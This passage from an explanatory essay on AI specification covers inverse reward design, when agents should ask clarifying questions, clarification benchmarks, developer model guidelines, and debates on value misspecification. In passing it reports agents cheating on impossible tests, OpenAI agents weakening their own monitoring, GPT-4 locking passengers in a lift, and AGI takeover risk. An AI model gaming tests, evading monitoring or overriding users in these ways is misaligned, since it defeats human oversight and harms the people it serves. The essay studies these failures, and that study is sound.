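so the robot should go round. Crossing would pay only if the probability of harm were below 5%. The literal robot treats the missing penalty as a penalty of zero, and crosses to gain 5.

The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* is more cautious than this arithmetic requires. It samples reward functions that fit the evidence and chooses the path whose worst score across the sample is highest. If the probability of harm were only 1%, the expected gain from crossing would be 4, but this robot would still go round as long as one function in its sample penalised lava heavily. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the worst case because averaging over the candidates discards the uncertainty. If lava seemed as likely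 to be very good as very bad, the average would be about zero and the robot would drive in.

The researchers tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots using the method touched lava less often than literal robots did. In one version, two sensors had always agreed during training, but on the test map lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot could head for the false target. The robot using the method went to a target on which both sensors agreed, because it could not tell which sensor Alice had meant it to rely on.

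The results were worse when Alice first trained a program to sort terrain into the three types she knew about. That program has no category for lava and may label it as the target, so the error occurs before the robot reasons about rewards.

The method also needs several things that an operator may be unable to supply:

- A record of the situations the designer had in mind. In the experiment this was a map, but few people who write a prompt list the cases they were thinking of.
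- A set of candidates that includes something close to the truth. If the robot sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, no simple weighting of those colours may match what Alice cares about.
- A designer whose mistakes are random. The method has no account of systematic errors, such as an assumption that every engineer in a company shares.
- A safe default. A robot on a lawn can stand still when it is unsure, but an aircraft on a wet runway cannot.

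A robot that avoids whatever is unfamiliar will also avoid valuable surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the remedy would be to use the robot's remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up this idea by having the system ask the designer to compare different reward functions. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applied similar caution to robots that learn from people's driving. Nobody had driven near water during the demonstrations, so how a standard robot treated water depended on the arbitrary values it started with. The researchers' robot measured its uncertainty about each terrain and avoided those it was least sure about.

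The idea also applies to the company that wanted its sales report early and asked for maximum speedup. Its managers had presumably seen cases where programs with a high speedup also finished early. "High speedup" and "early finish" fit those cases equally well, so the instruction could mean either. The two readings rank Program A and Program B differently, and a system that detected this could ask the company which program it prefers.

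A language model's prior is roughly the common sense it absorbed in training. Operators don't have to tell a current model that lava is dangerous. But the model is less likely to know that a particular company's backup folder holds the only copy of its contents, and it can't work that out by reasoning about the instruction.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the system's best guess is wrong, C the cost of a wrong guess and q the cost of a question. A simple rule is to ask when

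p × C > q

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of misreading a request, a misreading would take 60 minutes to fix, and answering a question would take the operator 2 minutes. Guessing would waste 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. With these times, it should ask whenever its chance of misreading is above 2/60, or about 3%.

The rule assumes that the answer will eliminate the chance of error. If it would only reduce that chance from 30% to 10%, asking saves 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes on average, still well above the 2 minutes it takes. But if the operator has gone home and the agent would sit idle until morning, asking delays the job by about 480 minutes, and guessing is better. The agent might also start with the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer.

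A wrong guess wastes less time when the operator can see it. If the agent states its assumption at the top of its work, the operator may catch a mistake early and fix it in 5 minutes. Guessing then wastes 1.5 minutes on average, which is less time than asking would take. Asking is better when nobody can undo the action. If deleting the wrong folder would destroy 100 hours of work, an agent that is 99% sure it has the right one would still lose an hour of work on average by guessing, so a 2-minute question is well worth asking.

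The rule also compares asking only with acting on the system's best guess, so it can favour asking when a safe alternative would be better. In the lava example, p × C is 50, so the rule favours asking a question that carries a penalty of 10. But going round adds a penalty of only 5 compared with crossing. Half the time, an answer would allow the robot to cross and avoid that extra 5, so the answer is worth 2.5 on average. The robot should ask only if the penalty for asking is less than 2.5, and otherwise go round.

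The hardest number to obtain is p. One can estimate it by counting how often a system's repeated answers differ, but the estimate is zero when the system makes the same wrong guess every time. Richter and Papadakis found that models often do this.

### Asking too often

Models guess many unstated wishes correctly, so an agent that asked about all of them would waste a lot of time. If a task involves 20 small choices, each with a 1% chance of a wrong guess that takes 5 minutes to fix, fixing wrong guesses would take one minute on average. Asking about every choice would take 40 minutes, at 2 minutes a question.

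Frequent questions can also make the answers less useful. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may start approving everything out of habit. Approving a request without reading it prevents no mistakes, and it may even do harm because the record will show that the user agreed.

One solution is to ask the important questions together at the start. In OpenAI's example, a user asks a model to plan and book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model sends one message listing the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections. The model can then make dozens of small decisions without interrupting the user.

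### Do agents ask when they should?

Two benchmarks from the spring of 2026 tested this, one on agents that were told to ask and one on agents that could choose whether to ask. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) started from 750 programming problems and made three flawed versions of each, 2,250 in all. GPT-4o removed the goal, removed technical details such as the sort order, or replaced a precise term with a vague one. Three senior engineers reviewed the results and discarded or rewrote about 12%.

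The researchers instructed eleven coding agents to ask for clarification. A script played the user and answered only what the agent asked about, so an agent that asked about the order might learn that the list should be "descending". Here are seven of the eleven:

| Agent | Missing details recovered | Average turn in which it recovered them | Score adjusted for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.49 | 0.72 |
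| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.90 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3% | 1.72 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 64.0% | 1.65 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.40 | 0.37 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 39.6% | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 38.5% | 1.60 | 0.28 |

The average turn is misleading by itself, because it counts only the details that an agent did recover. CodeLlama looks quick, but it never found most of what was missing. Li and colleagues therefore also calculate a score that gives less credit for late answers:

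score = (1 / number of missing details) × Σ 1 / log₂(turn + 1)

An agent earns points only for the details it recovers. Each detail earns 1 point if the agent recovers it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. An agent that recovers one of two details in the first turn and the other in the third scores 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5.

This penalty separates the two Qwen models, which recovered almost the same share. Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask about one detail, wait for the reply, and only then ask about another. GPT5-Coder usually put its questions into one message. The software around a model also seems to matter, since Aider, a code-editing program running on GPT-5, recovered far less than GPT5-Coder.

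Li and colleagues also found that GPT-4o solved 89.02% of problems after receiving the missing information, but only 8.94% without it. The gap is this large partly because the reviewers kept only requests that were impossible to solve without making assumptions. The differences between types of flaw are more informative. Without clarification, GPT-4o solved 10.37% of the problems with missing details, 9.76% of those with missing goals, and 6.71% of those with vague terms. Vague terms were also the hardest flaw for most of the agents to clarify, which fits the history of "scalable", a word that makes an incomplete sentence look complete.

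In *InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agents were not instructed to ask questions. At each step they could ask the user a question, write code, test the website or submit it. The researchers rewrote each of 101 website descriptions as four kinds of customer might phrase it, which produced 404 tasks. One customer gives almost no detail, another buries the request in chatter, a third describes everything in terms of feelings, and the last asks for things that contradict each other. A language model played the customers and answered the agents' questions.

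| Model | Questions per task | Requirements met (weighted) | Websites with features nobody requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.01 | 38.8% | 62.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.07 | 38.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 34.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.01 | 25.7% | 27.7% |

Qwen3.6-Plus had the best result of the nine models tested, and it asked only a handful of questions across all 404 tasks. Agents had a limit of 15 to 25 steps and used 5 to 13 on average, so the limit doesn't seem to explain why they asked so few questions. When they did ask, their questions identified a hidden requirement less than 40% of the time.

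The silence did the most harm with the customer who gave little detail. Qwen3.6-Plus met 26.5% of this customer's requirements, compared with 53.7% for the customer who rambled. Irrelevant text was much less harmful than missing information, which an agent can get only from the customer.

Wang and colleagues think models write extra code to make up for what they don't know, and the websites of the two best models did contain many features nobody had asked for. But the table does not show that asking leads to better websites. GPT-4.1 mini asked the most and still met fewer requirements than Qwen3.6-Plus, probably because it is a weaker programmer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rarely asked and added few unwanted features, perhaps because it wrote only about 137 lines of code per website, a tenth as many as Qwen. A better test would run the same model with and without an instruction to ask.

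The two benchmarks used different tasks and mostly different models, so their results are not directly comparable. Neither covers the models that were leading by the end of 2026. Still, the contrast suggests that many agents can ask useful questions but don't unless told to. If so, adding a sentence to the prompt that tells the agent to ask might help an operator more than using a better model.

### What developers tell their models

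OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each written down how their models should interpret people's requests. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. If the intent is unclear, the model should either give an answer that works on several readings or make a safe guess. It should also state its assumptions and ask for clarification where appropriate. It should assume users want roughly what a reasonable person would want, which spares them trivial questions.

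The standard is stricter for agents, which have to fill in missing details while acting in the world. An agent and its user should agree on a *scope of autonomy*, which covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop for approval. The agent may not exceed this scope, even if that seems to be in the user's interest. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should suggest archiving them instead, which lets the user get them back and so lowers C in the rule for asking.

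OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the document's foundation is now faithfulness to what people intend and value rather than literal obedience. In the new text, OpenAI also warns against the opposite error, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, a model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

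Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the revision in which a model helps somebody compare job offers. The model may take into account an earlier remark about wanting predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. In another example, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and the model can see an old order that mentions a severe peanut allergy. Before placing the order, the model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy. Even a small chance of error justifies asking, because the harm could be so great.

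In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. This is a fair criticism of any guidance on when to ask. Almost anyone would ask about the peanuts, but guidance matters most when the expected harm from a mistake is close to the burden of asking. thezvi also regrets that users can now explicitly switch off the control of side effects, which they previously could not override. According to Claude Opus, which the blogger consulted, this changed little in practice.

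OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that even a sufficiently intelligent model needs such a document, because intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective test, but cannot determine which trade-offs people ought to make. A model also rarely knows a user's whole situation or what the user will do with the answer. Even a brilliant engineer couldn't choose between the two fraud-detection designs without finding out what the bank wanted the software for.

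OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the document. It measures how well they do by having another model, GPT-5 Thinking, score each response from 1 to 7 against a written standard. People check the standards by labelling sample responses themselves and investigating any disagreement. This is a sensible precaution, but the grader faces the same problem as the model it grades, because it too must interpret a text somebody else wrote.

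Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the goals and unstated standards behind them. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working without waiting for an answer, but pausing to ask is usually worth the delay just before a destructive action. thezvi sees a widening contrast between Anthropic, which relies on character, and OpenAI, which relies on rules of action.

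Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, from September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. According to a report in THE Journal, a model must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

A rule of this kind would have prevented much of the cheating on impossible programming tests, where the honest course was to give up. It helps less when an agent wrongly concludes that a rule does not apply, because the agent then does not identify its action as a workaround. OpenAI's agents made this mistake when they took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring.

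Refusing to act is not always a safe way for a system to fail, and it was not for the A320 at Warsaw. In most office tasks, leaving the job unfinished and honestly explaining why does little harm. Where inaction is dangerous, someone must be able to lift a strict rule in time.

### Teaching reasons or teaching cases

A written document affects a model only through training, and a developer can train the model on examples of correct behaviour or on the reasons behind it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compares such approaches in experiments on older Claude models, which were tested in fictional dilemmas where they might misbehave.

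Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on it, but not on separate audits of their behaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

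Inverse reward design suggests one explanation. An example shows a system what its developer wants in that case, but it fits every interpretation that gives the same answer there. Alice could have trained her robot on a thousand maps of grass and dirt without teaching it anything about lava. A reason such as "don't destroy the robot to save a few minutes" also applies to terrain she never saw.

The experiments concerned ethical misbehaviour, so it is uncertain whether giving reasons would help as much with everyday requests, such as making a program faster or tidying a folder. A model may also learn to repeat a reason without acting on it. OpenAI similarly warns that training can produce a model that gives the right answers for reasons its developers did not intend, and then behaves differently in situations the training did not cover. An operator can apply the easier part of the lesson immediately,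 by stating an instruction's purpose. "Maximise speedup, because we want the report as early as possible" still uses a badly chosen measure, but it gives a system good grounds to choose Program A, or at least to ask.

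## How far does the parallel with software requirements hold?

Stating the purpose of an instruction helps both an AI model and a programmer, because both can use the purpose to fill in what the instruction omits. A compiler, the program that translates code into computer instructions, can't do this. An AI system therefore resembles the programmer in some ways and the program in others, so the lessons of requirements engineering apply to it unevenly.

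### Point by point

| | Ordinary software | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Written intent | Customers write down only part of what they want | So do people who write prompts and reward functions |
| Assumptions about the world | They can fail in new conditions | The same, but a general-purpose model meets more new conditions |
| Judge of the specification | The operator | The operator |
| Search for ways to satisfy the specification | Programmers choose a method in advance | The system may look for a method itself |
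| Background knowledge | The programmer has it, the program does not | The model has general knowledge but may know little about the operator |
| Objections | A programmer can object before building anything | A model can object, but often proceeds without asking |
| Source of behaviour | Code that engineers can read | Training as well as instructions |

Even with better engineering, the operator still has to judge the specification. According to *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a proof can show that a program matches its specification exactly, but an attacker can still exploit a mismatch between the specification and the world. A proof about an AI system would have the same limit.

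The largest difference is that an AI agent can search for ways to satisfy a requirement. An agent told to keep the number of entries at the zoo below the number of coins, and given control of the turnstile's barrier, might find that jamming the barrier also works. The turnstile software will never find that solution because it has no means of looking for alternatives.

Compilers are a partial exception. The programming language C leaves some operations undefined, such as reading the 101st item in a list of 100. The computer scientist Adam Chlipala explains in his essay *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* that a compiler may then treat the code that follows in any way, and may even delete a safety check that the programmer wrote. Programmers have worked for decades with a tool that exploits the literal wording of a specification to produce faster code. But people wrote the compiler's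 optimisation methods, while an agent can come up with methods that nobody listed.

Models are closer to programmers than to programs in their background knowledge. Yang and colleagues found that models meet many unstated requirements. But a programmer may also remember last month's meeting, know which customer complains most, and expect blame if the product fails.

Model updates also weaken the comparison. When other companies revise the components that ordinary software depends on, engineers rerun their tests. An operator can do the same with a new version of a model, but only for requirements that somebody has written down. There is probably no test for a requirement that the old model met without being told.

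### Contracts also leave gaps

A hired worker may be a better comparison than a program. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with employment and other contracts. Economists call a contract *complete* if it specifies the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would perfectly align the agent's interests with those of the person hiring, but people can rarely write one. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" doesn't specify what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

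Most of the reasons for these gaps have counterparts in AI:

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every circumstance | Designers can't foresee every side effect |
| More thought and drafting would cost too much | More design work would cost too much |
| A court could not verify the condition | No known method can teach the system the condition |
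| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to settle the point | Designers expect somebody else to settle the point |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should ask which incomplete reward works best. Economists have found that weaker incentives may work better. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can produce better teaching. Similarly, designers of a self-driving car may have to weaken its reward for speed if they can't reliably reward it for cooperating with other drivers.

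The comparison also shows that AI systems lack the *implied terms* of human contracts, which law and custom add to what the parties wrote. Suppose a robot earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. The room was empty during training, but now a vase stands in the way. The reward function has no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover with the same written terms would walk round it, knowing that breaking it could lead to a bill, dismissal, a bad reputation or shame.

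A rule against breaking vases would be a poor substitute. If the boxes contain equipment that injured patients need urgently, most people would sacrifice the vase, but perhaps not if the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want systems that can predict whether the surrounding community would condemn an action and count that condemnation against it, rather than systems with one community's values built in.

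Language models have since become good at the predictive part. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the text. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers got 59% right, and language models got 88%. The models' rate fell to about 60% when the parties had agreed on something unusual, but the models still did better than any of the human groups.

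Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals, and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. So a model may be a better guide to what people usually want than to what one unusual operator wants. The experiment tested only terms somebody had thought of. Arbel and Hoffman think many terms the parties never wrote are probably just as predictable, but this may not be true of events neither party imagined.

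A court does more than predict the missing term. A judge hears both sides, has no stake in the outcome and gives reasons, and a higher court can overturn the decision. An AI agent usually supplies the missing term alone and acts on it immediately, sometimes when its own score depends on the result.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) found no comparable safeguards in methods that train models on written principles. In one of its examples, GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. An earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly epidemic and a lockdown. When a couple asked for the lobby, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety, and released them only after the researchers told it that some time had passed.

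He et al. borrowed two remedies for ambiguous rules from the law. They rewrote the rules, as a legislature or agency might, and gave models instructions on how to interpret them, as legal conventions do for judges. In 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations, both remedies made a panel of models agree more often about whether a response complied with a rule. Agreement makes behaviour more predictable, but the models may still agree on a reading that the rule's author did not intend.

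For now, the model's training, the developer's written rules and any review by the operator take the place of courts and social norms, but none of them offers an independent hearing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield left open whether AI systems will also need specialised legal institutions.

### Systems that must work the first time

Courts usually settle disputes after something has gone wrong, but some engineers need their product to work the first time it encounters conditions they cannot fully reproduce. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has criticised AI safety researchers for rejecting these engineers' practices, and complained that almost none of the researchers wanted to "sit down and actually write a damn specification".

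Steven Byrnes answered him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). Byrnes is a physicist who worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe to the sun's outer atmosphere. He describes three practices:

- Engineers know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters.
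- They understand the device well enough to have strong reasons to expect that it will do so.
- They run many different tests and compare the results with their predictions, to expose problems that nobody had thought of.

Byrnes argues that the first practice can't apply in its usual form to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), by which he means AI that could found and run an innovative company on its own for years. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have given him a specification for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AGI would be valuable because it could work out what to do when its owners could not. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the owners could state a requirement, such as a profitable company, but nobody could derive the specification in advance.

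Yet Byrnes also thinks such a system needs at least high-reliability engineering, because people may get no second chance if AGIs behave unacceptably the first time they have a real opportunity to seize lasting power. He suggests that the specification would have to describe the system's motives or disposition instead of its individual actions, and says he doesn't know how to write or test such a specification.

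One objection is that developers need only specify what the AGI must *not* do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to achieve the necessary depth of understanding for that rule either, and that 300 pages of further rules would not help. Another objection is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can correct mistakes as they go. Byrnes compares this to addressing the fear that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere by first testing one with a tenth of the yield, then one with a fifth, even though these tests would not make the full-sized explosion safe.

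A reader of the essay suggested a more modest use of the methods, such as making a model 99.99% reliable at one narrow task. Byrnes accepts that this might be possible but distinguishes reliability from robustness. A car may be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail on a cold, wet road. This is the problem of false domain assumptions again, and more tests on the indoor track won't reveal it.

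Byrnes's argument is strongest when a task is both open-ended and irreversible. The online shop's checkout is neither, because its owner can say what a correct order is, watch the service and repair faults. For such tasks, the lessons of software engineering apply almost unchanged. Many current agents fall in between. An agent's operators can keep backups and limit its access, even though nobody can list in advance every file it should leave alone.

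Anton Troynikov proposes applying reliability engineering to what engineers *can* measure, such as the computing power and electricity that an AGI uses. Its owners could limit those resources even if nobody can predict its business strategy. Such limits would give engineers something definite to specify, but they would prevent only harm that needs a lot of computation. They wouldn't stop an AGI from deleting a company's only backup, for example, because that takes almost no computation.

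Specialists in older safety-critical systems also see value in the comparison. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on their experience with systems such as aircraft flight control to suggest how AI companies could develop and apply safety frameworks.

### At what level should the specification be written?

If a specification for advanced AI has to describe motives, "do what humans value" is an obvious candidate. Chlipala, who specialises in proving software correct, raises a philosophical objection and an engineering one to this starting point in an essay on *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the right goals.

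The philosophical objection is that life is organised in layers, and each could have its own version of alignment. Evolution shaped humans, for instance, and humans write programs that also do some optimising. Chlipala asks why the specification should favour the layer of individual humans. He also notes that people's moral concern has widened over time, and that a specification written 150 years ago might have protected only the writer's own race.

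His engineering objection is that human values would make a very long specification, and long specifications are the likeliest to contain mistakes. Separate concerns can also interact. If a specification has N concerns and engineers must check every pair, there are

N × (N − 1) / 2

pairs to check, or 45 for 10 concerns and 4,950 for 100. Instructing an AI to *learn* human values would shorten the specification, but Chlipala sees a danger in the learning period. A system with no values of its own yet might put people through manipulative experiments because these are an efficient way to discover their preferences.

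He suggests writing the top-level specification without mentioning humans at all. The AI could still build detailed internal models of people, but it would have to prove that they were useful. His precedent is a system for controlling a light bulb over the internet. He and his colleagues proved its application, compiler and processor correct as a single system. The proof uses specifications of the programming language and the processor, but if the complete proof succeeds, errors in these two specifications can't affect the guarantee about the bulb. An auditor therefore needs to trust only the specifications at the top and bottom.

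This result is useful for software because each layer added to the proof removes something that people would otherwise have to check, but it is less clear that it helps with alignment. The top-level specification for the bulb already states what its owner wants, so people can safely ignore the middle layers. If human values drop out of the top level of an AI's specification, some other goal has to replace them, and the proof can't show that people would accept the results. Chlipala grants that getting the top level right will remain difficult. The argument about layers doesn't remove that difficulty, since humans would still have to decide which layer to favour.

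His related proposal in *Abstraction boundaries and bubbles of legibility* is easier to connect with existing practice. He would redesign parts of the world so that automated reasoning works better there, and confine the hard problems to the boundaries between those parts and everything else. The zoo's turnstile does this on a small scale. Its hydraulic damper slows visitors down, so the programmer doesn't have to predict how people walk.

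### Have language models solved the specification problem?

Another response to long specifications is to let a language model supply the missing detail. People have disputed whether this solves the problem since 2023, and the dispute is largely about an older essay on wishes. Tales of wishes that come true exactly as worded are very old, and Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026) describes them as stories about the gap between what people say and what they intend.

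Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the idea more exact in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair wants to use it to rescue his mother from a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so he enters a formula that favours outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which fits the formula.

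The user could add a rule against explosions, but then his mother might fall from a window and break her neck. He also cares about her health, her state of mind and, to a lesser degree, the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

A reader objected that the pump would choose an explosion only under extreme pressure. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a firefighter would rescue the mother with probability 1/10, and the building would explode with probability 1/1,000,000. If the pump always keeps the explosion but resets 99% of rescues, the relative chances are

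rescue : explosion = (1/10 × 1/100) : 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 : 1

If it keeps only one rescue in 10 million, the ratio becomes 1:100 and the explosion is far more likely. So an incomplete wish that is fairly safe under weak optimisation becomes deadly under strong optimisation, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made part of this problem easier than MIRI expected. He accepts that MIRI never thought a highly intelligent machine would fail to understand people. His claim is about *value identification*, which means producing a function that rates outcomes roughly as people would, in a form that others can use. A machine that understood human values might still lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant.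 Barnett expected developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function.

Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, as evidence that MIRI had considered this task hard. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett predicted that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at such tasks.

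In a comment, Yudkowsky replies that Barnett's evidence concerns what a system believes, while the essay is about how much information has to get into its *preferences*. He uses 13,333 bits, or yes-or-no answers, as an illustrative figure, and says that anything between a hundred and a billion would pose much the same problem. A model can predict all of those answers correctly and still aim at something else. In a shorter note added to the essay in 2024, he points out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI and that he never meant it to show that machines can't understand wishes.

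Barnett's supporters reply that instructions can now be short because a program could ask a language model what is good. One critic objects that a program could also call a random phone number and ask whoever answers, which would not solve alignment. Others consider the analogy unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system's own reasoning.

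Barnett also objects that Yudkowsky's distinction leaves out what models do. They generally carry out a user's request, rather than predicting what the user wants and then doing something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom anticipated this kind of success in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, warning that AI might become steadily safer as it grew more capable, until it was powerful enough for its goals to diverge dangerously from people's. Barnett answers that today's models show no sign of biding their time, so their good behaviour is still some evidence that alignment is easier than people feared.

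DeepMind's three specifications help to locate the disagreement between Barnett and Yudkowsky. Barnett's strongest evidence is that language models bring the design specification closer to the ideal one, because developers no longer have to write down every detail of what people value. Yudkowsky's main concern is that the revealed specification, which describes what the system does, may still differ from both. Both can be right. The agents that knowingly cheated on contradictory programming tests support Yudkowsky's distinction, because they understood the task and did something else. But they were only gaming tests, which is far from seizing power, and many other models did what the user wanted.

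A willing and well-informed system might still be hard to instruct. Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would have options that no human has imagined and that don't fit human concepts well. If so, asking a model how an average person would judge an outcome gives little guidance, because the average person would have no settled judgement about it.

### Which observations would count?

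Barnett, or someone making his case, replied to Yudkowsky by asking whether two observations would contradict Yudkowsky's theory. The first is a model that matches a 99th-percentile human on long computer-based tasks, such as remote jobs lasting months, and still follows instructions as intended and lets people modify it or switch it off. The second is AI-driven research leading, without a catastrophe along the way, to technology advanced enough for shops to sell strawberries that are identical down to the cell.

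Yudkowsky's side would gain support if a model could state correctly what its operator wants but acted against it when it had a real opportunity, especially if more capable models did so more often. Vojta Kovarik, replying to Barnett, accepts that current models care about people's preferences to some extent, but doubts that this would survive much stronger optimisation. He would become more optimistic if developers built models that users could not trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters.

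The evidence so far is mixed. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) puts the danger that training a model purely to predict text would produce an agent with goals of its own at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated on the contradictory programming tests, which is the kind of result Barnett would expect. However, OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring, which is closer to what Yudkowsky fears.

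Good behaviour in ordinary use can't settle the disagreement, because Barnett expects it to last and Bostrom's scenario also includes it until AI becomes powerful. Tests are more informative when a model believes that nobody is checking, or when its grader rewards something other than what its operator wants, as in the experiment that taught two copies of a model opposite claims about graders. Even these tests can be run only on existing models, and the two sides disagree most about later ones.
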